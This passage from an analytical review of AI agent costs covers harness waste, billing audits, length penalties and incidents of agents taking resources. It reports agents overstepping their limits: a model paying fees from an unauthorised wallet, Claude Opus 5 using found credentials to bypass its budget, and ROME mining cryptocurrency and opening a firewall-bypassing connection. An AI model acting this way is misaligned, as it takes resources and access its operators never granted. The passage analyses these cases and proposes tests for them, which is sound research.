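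A vague request might also make an agent use more tokens because it has to search for the right place to work. Trivedi and Schmitt left file and function names out of their task descriptions because an agent given those names could skip the search. Exploration took 30% of Sonnet 4.5's turns in Bai and colleagues' study, so the reduction from supplying names could be sizeable. A developer can measure it by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the file names.

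### Changing only the harness

A harness can multiply an agent's token use while the agent waits, without the model doing any more useful work. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, published by the small software firm Relux Works in September 2026, describes a Codex agent that was waiting for other agents to finish. It was running in goal mode, in which the harness keeps restarting the model until it meets a goal. The harness restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and counted it as waiting only if it had just checked on a running process. In 48 minutes, the harness restarted the model 173 times, and each time the model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens.

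Codex did have a tool for pausing, but by default it offered the tool only to GPT-6 Astra, and this agent was running a different model. If the harness had notified the model when the other agents finished, the model would have needed only one more turn. Relux Works estimates that an hour of waiting uses 83 to 188 million input tokens. Across the firm's sessions, 97.8% of input came from the cache, so the waiting wasted much less money than it would have at the uncached price.

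That summer, 52 of the firm's 3,808 sessions used goal mode, and those 52 accounted for half of all input tokens. People probably choose goal mode for long jobs, which would have used many tokens without it. The firm linked its description of the mechanism to Codex's source code but did not publish the session logs, and it had not yet tested its fix at scale. Running the same jobs with the pause tool on and off would show how much of the token use came from the restarts.

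The harness also determines whether failed tool calls stay in the history. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied how failed actions in the history affect a model's later decisions, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated household tasks. The model succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failures took up at least 40% of the history. Hard tasks cause more failures, so this comparison alone can't show that the failed actions in the history lowered the success rate.

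The researchers therefore paused tasks partway through and added text to the history without changing the state of the task or the number of actions remaining. Adding three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 points, and adding the same amount of neutral text lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points, so most of the harm came from the extra text. Across all the versions they tried, failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of equal length.

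Wang and colleagues measured success rates, not token use. Removing one old failure raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. This matters for cost because when an agent succeeds less often, each success costs more once the failed attempts are included. A developer could test the effect on saved sessions by resuming each one with and without its failed calls. The harness would have to keep any error message that the agent still needs. Editing the history can also break the cache, so the comparison should cover the total cost per completed task.

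### The Codex usage spikes of June 2026

In late June 2026, Codex users complained that their usage allowances were running out much faster than normal. Some reported that a single message had used up their five-hour allowance. On its status page, OpenAI described the impact as limited and attributed some of the reports to its abuse and fraud systems, which had wrongly limited certain accounts. If so, those users' agents may not have used any extra tokens.

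The company's investigation continued, and Sottiaux later gave a different account. "There wasn't one central issue", says the post in the Codex Resets log, which also announced another reset of everyone's limits. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Codex48小时两次被迫重置，token额度消耗太快的真相来了* (2026) lists the causes that Sottiaux reported on 30 June:

- Codex ran automatic code reviews too often.
- A fault in how it divided up tasks created extra subtasks.
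- It repeatedly retried failed prompts in the background.
- It misclassified some usage and displayed it wrongly.

OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and fixed the duplicated work and retries, according to Huxiu, whose article doesn't say how much each fault contributed. The reporting errors used no tokens themselves, but they made it harder to trace the tokens used by the reviews, subtasks and retries. Codex had counted automatic reviews as use of GPT-5.4, so a customer reading the usage chart could have blamed the wrong model. The chart had also counted requests that never finished.

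One customer's question on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, fits this account. The customer's dashboard showed 12,092 turns in a month, far more of them from automatic reviews than from the models the customer had chosen. The dashboard counted turns, though, and a short review may use far fewer tokens than a coding turn.

All the reported faults were in the software around the model or in the metering, so the spikes are not evidence that the model had learned to use more or was seeking resources. An outsider could not have established this from the percentage of the allowance remaining. *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool* (2026) points out that Codex drew on the same credits as ChatGPT and several other OpenAI products, so work in another product could lower the percentage. A customer needs a log of individual requests that shows which product and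 model handled each one, whether it finished, and how many fresh, cached and output tokens it used.

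## Agents that overspend and agents that take resources they were not given

In 2026, an accounting agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 using only the access its owner had given it. Another agent spent six cents through a channel outside its budget. The second case is better evidence of resource-seeking, because that agent obtained something nobody had granted it.

An agent can have access to a resource without having permission to use it. If an operator gives an agent a cloud account and asks it to set up servers, the agent has permission to use that account, even if it wastes money. An agent that finds a password among its files and tries it on another service has exceeded its permissions, even if the password works.

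### Overspending with permission

The $50,000 case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the report for the trade press, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the incident in detail. A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and let it read and change the billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software and disrupted live transactions.

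That is about $3.30 per request and more than four requests a second. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, $3.30 buys 66,000 output tokens, far more than a model can write in a quarter of a second. Either many requests ran at once or most of the money was spent on something other than output tokens. Churchill doesn't say which, though anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know.

Churchill says the agent kept trying to finish its task because nobody had told it when to stop. This account fits undiscouraged consumption. The agent acquired nothing it could use later, and its requests were within the access the company had given it. Churchill attributes the loop to the agent's reasoning, but a harness that automatically retried failed steps could have produced a similar bill.

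The $6,531 bill of May 2026 is harder to classify because the agent did acquire resources. Its operator had asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network for practising internet routing. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), the agent rented five large servers from Amazon for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. Each time a deployment failed, the agent repeated it and created duplicate servers. The bill built up in about 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894.

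Spread over five servers and 24 hours, $6,531 comes to about $54 per server per hour. That is many times what Amazon normally charges for a machine of that size, so the duplicates or some other charge must account for most of the bill. The agent ended up with far more computing power than it needed, but this is a case of overspending because it rented everything through an account its operator had given it without a spending limit.

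Cross also claims that the agent resisted being shut down, but the details in the article don't support this. People on the network tried to confuse the agent and exhaust its context, and it kept working. It stopped when the operator shut it down. Ignoring strangers who try to derail a task is not resistance to shutdown, and operators will often want an agent to ignore them.

Cross's account also names the blogger Lan Tian as the operator. But *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) has sections on working out the operator's intentions and on misleading the agent, so Lan Tian was evidently an onlooker. Another section covers wasting the agent's outgoing network traffic, which Amazon charges for. If onlookers succeeded, hostile input caused part of the bill.

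### A wallet and an unmetered channel

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating an app for trading cryptocurrency. To test the app on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network, it had to pay fees in practice tokens. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own disclosure, that the model tried and failed to get free tokens, then paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use.

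The tokens had little real-world value, so "robbed" exaggerates the loss, but the model still took a resource nobody had given it. It took the tokens because it needed them for the test, and it had tried a free source first, which suggests that it wanted them only to finish the task. Rerunning the task with free tokens available would test this. If the model then did not take tokens from the wallet, that would be strong evidence that it did not seek them for their own sake.

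The six-cent case comes from *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an environment for testing whether agents can improve other models. The researchers gave each agent a budget, usually $500 per run, for services such as training a model, testing it and generating data with stronger models. They paid separately for the agent's own reasoning, so its workspace contained the credentials for the model it ran on.

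Soon after one run began, Claude Opus 5 listed the settings of its workspace and found these credentials. It used them to send requests to about 14 models, checking its remaining budget before and after each request. The budget didn't change, which confirmed that the requests were bypassing it. The requests also broke a rule that the agent could generate data only with Opus 5 itself. A separate agent monitoring the run reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run. By then 15 requests had succeeded, using about 102,000 tokens worth $0.06.

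The agent's budget checks are more revealing than the amount. It checked its balance around every request, which it would have had little reason to do if it had picked up the wrong credentials by mistake. The checks suggest that it was finding out whether the requests were free. This doesn't show that it valued compute for its own sake, because free requests would also have left more of the $500 for its assigned task of improving the target model.

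The agent's next actions might have distinguished these explanations, but the researchers reasonably stopped the run before it could use the channel at scale. The agent never submitted a model, so it received no score that could show whether the extra requests would have helped. The experiment also did not train Opus 5, so it can't show whether a training reward would have risen with the behaviour.

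The study reports 13 other Opus 5 runs. If the researchers discarded no others, the agent bypassed its budget in one run out of 14. If the runs were also independent and each had the same chance of a bypass, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 34%.

The other runs give some evidence that the agents did not pursue compute as a goal. In the main experiment, each of six models had a total of $2,500 for five runs. GPT-6 Sol spent the least, $162 (6.5%), and Claude Opus 5.5 spent the most, $2,084 (83.3%). Each budget was tied to a key issued for a single run, so an agent had no evident way to save the remainder for later. GPT-6 Sol therefore had a reason to spend the remaining $2,300 if it valued using compute, but it didn't. It also had the lowest overall score, so it may have stopped too early.

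A larger budget sometimes led to more spending without a better result. When Meng and colleagues doubled Opus 5's budget on a set of command-line tasks from $500 to $1,000, its spending rose from $440 to $869 and its score fell by six percentage points. They ran the test only once at each budget, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

The ROME case is the most puzzling because the agent's behaviour did not help with its task. ROME is an open model that a team using Alibaba's cloud trained to write code and operate software. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach internal systems.

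The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the alerts with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted processors from training to mining, and in one instance it had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the firewall. None of this was part of the agent's tasks or necessary for them.

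The team found the problem through firewall alerts; its training curves had shown no sign of it. Its account of the incident leaves out the commands the agent ran, the number of episodes, the processor time lost and who would have received the cryptocurrency. The most important omission is whether episodes with mining earned more reward than other attempts at the same tasks.

Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether training taught the model to mine. ROME's coding tasks came with tests that checked the agent's work, and mining doesn't help code pass a test. If mining was unrelated to success, training would have made it more likely after some successful attempts and less likely after some failed ones, and these effects would roughly cancel out. If the reward had favoured mining, mining should have become more common during training. The team saw no clear pattern over time, but it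 published no counts, so this is only weak evidence that the reward didn't favour mining.

The team calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, which would mean that it served some further purpose. Cryptocurrency is useful to an agent only if the agent can spend it, and the team says that the tasks didn't require mining and identifies no other purpose for it.

The model may instead have reproduced something from its training data, which included code from public repositories and terminal sessions from developer forums. Public code includes mining scripts. Or the agent may have installed a package with a hidden miner, in which case its action led to mining that the model never chose. The commands it ran would help show whether this happened, because starting a known mining program looks different from installing an ordinary coding library. A hidden miner would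 be a poorer explanation for the outside connection, which the team says the agent set up and used.

After the incident, the team built training examples in which an agent encounters a security trap and acts safely. Counting mining episodes before and after training on these examples would show whether the behaviour persists.

### Why many goals make resources useful

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, because money and computing power help with almost anything. Philosophers now call this instrumental convergence. The argument requires only that an agent plan ahead and recognise that a resource would help, not that it value resources for themselves.

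Suppose, for example, that an agent can either finish immediately, which leads to one outcome, or first obtain a server, which lets it choose among three others. A goal assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so for 75% of goals the agent does better by getting the server.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a much more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They defined the power of a position roughly as how well an agent could do from it, averaged over many goals. In the example, power is 0.75 with the server and 0.5 without it. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most goals is to keep more options open.

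The example assumes that the server is free. If obtaining it costs c, the share of goals for which it is worthwhile is

(1 − c) − (1 − c⁴)/4

This gives 75% when the server is free, 50% when it costs 0.25 and 27% when it costs 0.5. A high enough cost can remove most of the incentive if the agent can't avoid it. Opus 5's unmetered requests show how this can fail when the charge applies to only one channel, which gives an agent a reason to look for another.

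The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses an optimal policy and that its goals are spread evenly over the outcomes. Trained models often choose badly, and developers don't pick the models' goals at random. Turner (2022) later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained on a reward need not come to pursue that reward, so a theorem about optimal policies is by itself little guide to what a trained model will do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to agents that don't choose optimally, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards many different outcomes.

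Gallow (2024) found in *Instrumental Divergence* that a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that leave more choices open later, but has no general bias towards acquiring resources. Whether a resource opens up more choices depends on the situation; for example, a second server doesn't help an agent that only has to look up a file.

Omohundro's simpler argument explains the wallet case well, because the model needed tokens to test the app. It could also explain Opus 5's unmetered requests. It doesn't explain ROME's mining unless the agent had some use for the proceeds. It explains overspending even less well, because Omohundro expected such systems to use resources efficiently as well as acquire them. An agent that makes 15,000 requests to fix one empty value is wasting resources it could have used for other things.

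### Tasks that call for balance or restraint

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models stop consuming when they have enough. They put two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple text simulations. At each step, the model saw the full history and chose how much to consume by giving one or two numbers. Each model ran each simulation ten times, for 100 steps per run.

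| Task | What it called for | What the models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | A steady harvest that leaves enough to regrow | GPT-4o mini tended to take too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one level near a target | Consume when it is low, wait when it is high | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two levels near their targets | The same, for each level separately | In some runs, one level rose far above its target |
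| Divide up to ten units per step between two stocks | A roughly even balance | Both tended to put everything into one stock |

The third task produced the most extreme run. Each level had a target of 100 and an allowed margin of 10 on either side. GPT-4o mini began sensibly, then consumed more and more of the second resource. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units per step, and the level was 10,984 above its target. It earned 325 points for consuming and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. The simulation reported both amounts to the model.

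In one run of the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first stock from step 11 until the end. Rewards shrank as a stock grew, so by step 100 those ten units earned 0.9 points, when they would have earned 6.3 in the neglected stock. The model also lost 460 points per step because of the imbalance. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions helped, but some failures remained.

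In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini answered 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 on successive steps, and near the end 310, 315, 320 and 325. The simplest summary seems to be that the model was continuing a number sequence. As described, the task had no upper limit on consumption, so a system trying to maximise it could have answered with an enormous number at the first step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose see a resemblance to a runaway optimiser, a system that pushes one quantity up without limit, but they also suggest this kind of copying as one of several possible causes, along with a default tendency to maximise and difficulty keeping several objectives in view.

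GPT-4o mini's harvesting supports the copying explanation. In one run it settled into a cycle of taking 2, 3 and 4 units while the resource stood at its maximum of 20. Under the simulation's formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step and the resource would still have grown back to 20 each time. A model whose goal was to consume would have harvested more.

Researchers could test for copying by hiding the earlier answers and showing the model only the current levels and the rules. The tasks don't require the history, so a model that understands them should still do well. If the runaway consumption stopped, the history was probably contributing to it.

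The researchers identified the failures by reading the logs and did not report how often they occurred. Some runs had no failures. The experiments show that these two models could consume far past the point where it helped, despite large stated penalties. But the food was simulated and the rules allowed the models to consume it, so they weren't taking anything they had not been given. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

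### Testing for resources as a goal

None of this evidence shows that a model has the goal of acquiring resources. The table lists four observations that would help settle the question.

| Situation | What an agent with resources as a goal would do | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More resources no longer help the task | Keep acquiring them | ROME's tasks did not need mining, but its cause is unclear. RSIGym agents left part of their budgets unspent. |
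| Acquiring them carries a penalty | Accept some loss on the task to get them | Two older models consumed despite penalties in BioBlue, possibly by copying their earlier answers. |
| A cheaper, permitted route is available | Take the extra resources anyway | OpenAI's model tried to get free tokens first, but it used the wallet only after that failed. |
| The tasks are unrelated | Acquire resources in many of them | ROME's alerts recurred across training runs. In RSIGym, one Opus 5 run bypassed the budget. |

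Only BioBlue tested restraint, and its models did not have to take anything without permission. The other observations come from agents that were working on something else, and the researchers ran no comparison that changed only the usefulness or cost of the resource.

A better experiment could use a closed test environment with a spare computing account that the agent can reach but is clearly told not to use. Without a clear instruction, the agent might reasonably assume that the account is available to it. Each task would come in two versions that differ only in whether the agent already has enough compute to finish. If the agent uses the spare account in 30 of 100 runs when it is short of compute and in 1 of 100 when it isn't, it is almost certainly taking compute in order to finish the task. If the counts are 30 and 28, a shortage of compute explains very little of the behaviour.

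Habit could still explain the second result. To test this, the experimenter could vary the resource as well as the task, offering money in one task, storage in another and access to other people's accounts in a third. An agent that only starts a mining program may be reproducing a script from its training data. If it collects all of these resources across unrelated tasks, and accepts worse results to do so, its behavior would be much harder to explain without assuming it has a goal.

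The experimenter should also add a penalty for extra compute and then record the agent's use of every channel, including those the penalty doesn't cover. Otherwise an agent that shifts its use to a channel without a penalty would seem to have cut back.

Finding no incidents is weak evidence that they are rare unless the test includes many runs. If an agent leaves the spare account alone in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 incidents in a million similar sessions.

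## Deciding what to charge for and who pays

A developer can calculate the penalty per token, λ, from what the tokens cost and how much a correct answer is worth to the user.

### From the value of an answer to a price per token

Suppose a correct answer is worth $0.50 and 1,000 output tokens cost $0.01. One token costs $0.00001, and dividing that by the value of the answer gives

λ = 0.00001 / 0.50 = 0.00002

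Another 10,000 tokens cost $0.10, a fifth of what a correct answer is worth, so they are justified only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 20 percentage points, or 0.002 percentage points per token.

The value in this formula is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. If a wrong answer also does $2 of damage, the difference is $2.50 and λ falls to 0.000004. The same 10,000 tokens then need to add only 4 points.

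Waiting can cost more than the tokens. Suppose the model writes 100 tokens a second and the person waiting earns $36 an hour, or a cent a second. The extra 10,000 tokens take 100 seconds, so they cost $1.00 in waiting time and ten cents in token charges. The $1.10 total is more than an answer worth 50 cents can justify. If the job runs overnight and nobody is waiting, the tokens still cost ten cents.

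The idea behind λ is much older than language models. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposed weighing the benefit of further reasoning against the resources and time it uses. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, treated each computation as an action whose value is how much it is expected to improve the system's results compared with acting now, minus the loss from the delay. A computation that can't change what the system does therefore has no benefit. In the 50-cent example, a check that turns a wrong answer into a right one 2% of the time is worth one cent, so it should use no more than 1,000 tokens.

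Working out the value of every possible computation would itself take a lot of computing, so Russell and Wefald suggested judging each one as if it were the last before acting. This shortcut can stop a system too early. Suppose a calculation takes 3,000 tokens and raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 90%, but only once it is complete. It costs 3 cents, which a gain of just 6 percentage points would justify, so the 50-point gain is well worth it. But a system that considered only the next 1,000 tokens would stop, because those tokens alone bring no gain. Stopping when the next token is worth less than it costs works only if the chance of success rises fairly smoothly. Otherwise, it is better to price a whole stretch of work.

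### Tokens, money, time and energy

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on coding tasks and found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran Claude Code and found that output made up about 10% of the cost, while storing text in the cache and rereading it made up about 80%. A charge on output alone would therefore cover about half the cost of the first system and about a tenth of the cost of the second.

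Counting all tokens equally can mislead too. Weinberger and Hozez tested tools that shorten the output of commands before the agent reads it. They ran Claude Code on 103 tasks with and without each tool and recorded the actual bill. The most aggressive tool removed an estimated 38.4% of tool-output tokens but raised the bill by 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 11.3%.

Tool output accounted for about 3.3% of the cost of these tasks, so removing 38.4% of it could save little more than 1% of the total. The agent also took slightly more turns, 4.69 on average instead of 4.46, and reread the whole prompt in each one. It may have been searching again for text the tool had removed, but the experiment didn't isolate this cause. Extra turns can't explain every increase, because another tool raised the cost by 48.4% even though the agent took fewer turns.

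*An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) also found that the number of turns mattered more than how far a tool compressed the text. The most reliable saving came from removing descriptions of tools the agent didn't need, which the model would otherwise reread at every turn. Compressing the content saved only about 2% per turn, but this accumulated and exceeded the other savings after about six turns.

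The evidence that the harness alone can change the cost of a software feature 2.5-fold is much weaker. In *Token Price Is the Wrong Number*, the engineer velimattiv (2026) had a dozen models build the same login feature, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing each attempt until it was good enough to merge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the merged feature cost $11.99 in one Claude Code set-up, between $11.74 and $16.83 in GitHub Copilot, and $29.38 in OpenCode. The OpenCode figure comes from a single run, in a harness velimattiv had little experience with. Settings also affected the cost. With the newer Sonnet 5, Claude Code cost about twice as much as Copilot, but lowering the effort setting cut the cost of writing the feature from about $10 to $5.24.

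The cheapest run in that experiment cost $5.56 and took 56 minutes, while the fastest cost $29.93 and took 26 minutes. Paying for the faster one makes sense only if delay costs more than about $49 an hour. The model with the lowest coding cost, MAI-Code-1-Flash, wrote the feature for 5 to 8 cents, but its work needed so much review that the total was $8 to $17. On a different feature, the reviewer approved code that passed as few as 12 of 38 tests, so the cost of a merged feature doesn't always include the cost of making it correct.

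If tests can detect failures and a retry is likely to work, the best effort level is the one with the lowest cost per success. Suppose low effort succeeds 60% of the time for $1 and high effort succeeds 80% of the time for $1.50. With retries, low effort is better because a success costs $1.67 on average, compared with $1.88 at high effort. Without retries, high effort is better if a success is worth $10, because the extra 20 percentage points are worth $2 and cost 50 cents. The calculation with retries assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a task once may well misunderstand it again.

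Output tokens are a reasonable measure of energy use when comparing two versions of the same model on the same hardware. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, assume that the energy used to generate an answer rises in proportion to its length, and they cite measurements that support this, including their own. Tokens are a poor measure across different models, because a larger model generally uses more energy per token. Price isn't a reliable substitute either, because it also reflects the provider's margin and discounts.

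### When the provider earns more from longer answers

Under per-token billing, a provider can profit from compute that isn't worth its price to the user. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, give an example in which each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user and providers charge 25% more than their costs. One provider can run its model in either of two modes:

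| Mode | Accuracy | Price | User's benefit after paying | Provider's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low compute | 70% | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| High compute | 90% | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |

High compute adds 20 points of accuracy, worth $0.40 to the customer, but raises the price by $0.94. The provider can still choose it because its only rival can offer the customer a net benefit of at most $0.38. Competition limits the excess, since if the rival could offer $0.60, the provider would lose the customer unless it returned to low compute.

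In simulated markets with small open models, the best possible outcome for users and providers combined was up to 19% better than the one the market reached. The simulations used measured accuracy and token counts, but the researchers assumed the profit margins and the value of accuracy. The results show what providers have an incentive to do, which may differ from what real providers do.

The study's remedy is an auction in which providers bid a price and a level of quality. The provider offering the best value wins and charges a price that leaves the user with the value the runner-up offered. Providers then do best by choosing the amount of compute that maximises quality minus cost. In the example, the winner would use low compute, and the combined benefit to the user and provider would rise from $0.80 to $1.15. But the user would pay $0.90 and get a benefit of $0.50, down from $0.55 in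 the ordinary market, so the whole gain would go to the provider. The auction also needs a trusted platform and a way to measure quality, which is easier for maths than for advice.

A flat subscription reverses the incentive, because the fee is fixed and each needless token only adds to the provider's costs. A hardware shortage also weakens the incentive to pad answers, even under per-token billing. When the machines are full, padding earns the provider nothing extra because it displaces tokens that could have been sold to another customer. OpenAI sells its models both ways, so a wordier model would increase both its revenue from customers who pay per token and its cost of serving subscribers.

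Nobody outside the companies knows whether these incentives affect training. Length bias and outcome-only rewards could explain why models write more than they need to, even at a company that lost money on every extra token. Developers offer low effort settings, and GPT-6 Astra reasons more briefly than several competing models. This is weak evidence against deliberate padding, since a company may also shorten answers to attract customers. Internal records would be much better evidence, for example if they showed that a company tested a length penalty, found that it didn't hurt accuracy, and dropped it because it would reduce revenue.

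### Checking the bill

A provider can also overcharge without making the model write more, because the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider could report it as four. Artola Velasco and colleagues considered a provider that had to reveal the model's token probabilities and could report only plausible sequences. With one small model, the provider could still overcharge by up to 11.2%, or by 0.28% under stricter sampling settings. They propose charging by the character, which removes any reason to misreport how the text divides into tokens, though the provider would still earn more from a longer text.

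Hidden reasoning gives a dishonest provider more room, because the customer has no text to count. Researchers proposed three audits in 2025:

- In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens. An auditor checks a sample of them to verify the count and to see whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer.
- *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a way to estimate the length of the reasoning from the question and answer, for comparison with the bill.
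- In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), the provider shares details of how it generated the output with a trusted third party, which uses a statistical test to look for overstated counts.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider could defeat all three, because each relies on evidence the provider supplies. The paper recommends using evidence the provider doesn't control, such as records from secure hardware or a third party that reruns the work.

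Agents add another difficulty because their requests may pass through a broker that counts one genuine receipt twice. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) proposes a system in which providers sign receipts that link charges to particular calls. The system adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. The receipts can help show which calls a customer is paying for, but they can't show whether those calls needed so many tokens.

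Even an accurate token count could include padding if the provider secretly makes the model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, devised a test that customers can run themselves. The customer asks a question, then sends it again in a separate request that encourages a longer answer. Normally the second answer should be much longer, but a service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them. For example, growth from 200 tokens to 500 would look normal, while growth from 2,000 to 2,200 would be suspicious. The test combines results from 20 questions because one odd answer is weak evidence.

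On four open models, the test caught padding about 85% of the time and raised false alarms less than 2% of the time. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. If the false-alarm rate were the same for those services, we would expect less than one false alarm among the 15. But a model that learned to be wordy during training might give the same result, so a flag doesn't prove that the provider tampered with the service. The test also assumes that the customer can see all the output, so it can't check hidden reasoning.

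### Estimating the cost before starting

Bai and colleagues found that agents are poor at predicting their own token use. A cheap trial run can give a useful estimate instead. Smékal tested this with 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five coding tasks, using twelve versions of each request and three effort settings. The method uses four tasks to learn how cost changes with the request and the effort setting. One low-effort run of the fifth task then shows whether that task is generally cheap or expensive.

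Without a trial run, the median error in predicting the fifth task's cost was 161%. One trial, costing about 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, while ten trials, costing $1.13, reduced it only to 25%.

Maximum effort cost about 4.8 times as much as low effort on average. If a low-effort trial of a new task cost $0.20, a rough estimate for maximum effort would be $0.96. In the experiment, budgets had to be 1.9 times the estimate to cover the average cost of 90% of the settings, so the budget for this task would be about $1.82.

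The evidence comes from one model and five tasks. The model solved each of four tasks at least 98% of the time across all settings, so a low-effort trial would usually have solved them. A forecast is more useful when low effort is likely to fail, and the experiment hardly tested that case.

In the same runs, cutting a full specification to a bare description of what the user needed raised the cost by 29.7%, with no measurable change in the success rate.

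### Rewarding staff for using tokens

Some companies have treated token use as evidence of good work. This in effect gives λ the wrong sign, because employees get credit for each extra token whether or not it improves the result. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce and a dashboard on which Meta employees competed to use the most tokens. Amazon shut down a similar leaderboard after reports that staff were inflating their use.

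Agarwal and colleagues also followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (recorded changes to code). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (at the 10th). JetBrains had not set a spending target, so engineers trying to meet one can't explain the weak link between tokens and commits.

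Commits are an incomplete measure of output. In 89% of survey responses about coding agents, technical staff reported using the agents for something besides writing code, such as research or planning. Tokens that didn't lead to a commit might have gone to a useful investigation or a dead end, and the token count doesn't show which.

Dividing tokens by commits doesn't solve the problem. In a week with twice as many commits, an engineer used only about 1.2 times as many tokens, or 40% fewer per commit. But the engineer may have had more code to commit that week, including code written by hand.

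A spending leaderboard can reward mistakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, was near the top of his company's leaderboard when he ran up $1,000 in one weekend of coding. Jenkins said some of the money was wasted because the agent had led him in directions he didn't want.

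Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which task each agent session served, so that a company can compare the spending with the outcome. With enough records, the company could estimate what a successful result is worth for each kind of task and set λ accordingly.

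## Penalising excess during training

With the simplest length penalty, training maximises

E[R] − λ·E[T]

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens or steps, and λ is the price of each. Zhai and colleagues recommend this as the smallest change that gives a model a reason to stop.

The earlier problem needs three successes, each attempt works half the time, and the reasoner can't detect which attempts worked. The table shows the best number of attempts at four penalty levels for this problem and for a harder one that needs six successes.

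| Price per attempt | Best number of attempts (three successes needed) | Chance of success | Best number of attempts (six successes needed) | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 12 | 98.1% | 20 | 97.9% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 91.0% | 15 | 84.9% |
| 0.06 | 8 | 85.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the penalty per attempt from 0.01 to 0.05 saves three attempts on the easier problem, but lowers accuracy by 7 points on that problem and by 13 points on the harder one. At 0.06, the harder problem is no longer worth starting, because fifteen attempts would incur a total penalty of 0.90 and succeed only 84.9% of the time. A small increase in a single penalty can therefore make a model stop attempting hard problems.

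### Linear penalties

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which a small Llama model lost 0.005 of reward for every token, whether or not its answer was right. After 50 training steps, its average answer to grade-school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The paper treats this as evidence that penalising length is not enough, but the size of the penalty explains much of the result. Using 49 fewer tokens raised the average reward by 0.245, while losing 18.3 points of accuracy lowered it by only 0.183, so the shorter answers scored better overall. The penalty was 250 times the 0.00002 per token calculated earlier for an answer worth 50 cents.

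A common alternative applies the penalty only to right answers:

reward = 1 − γL if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

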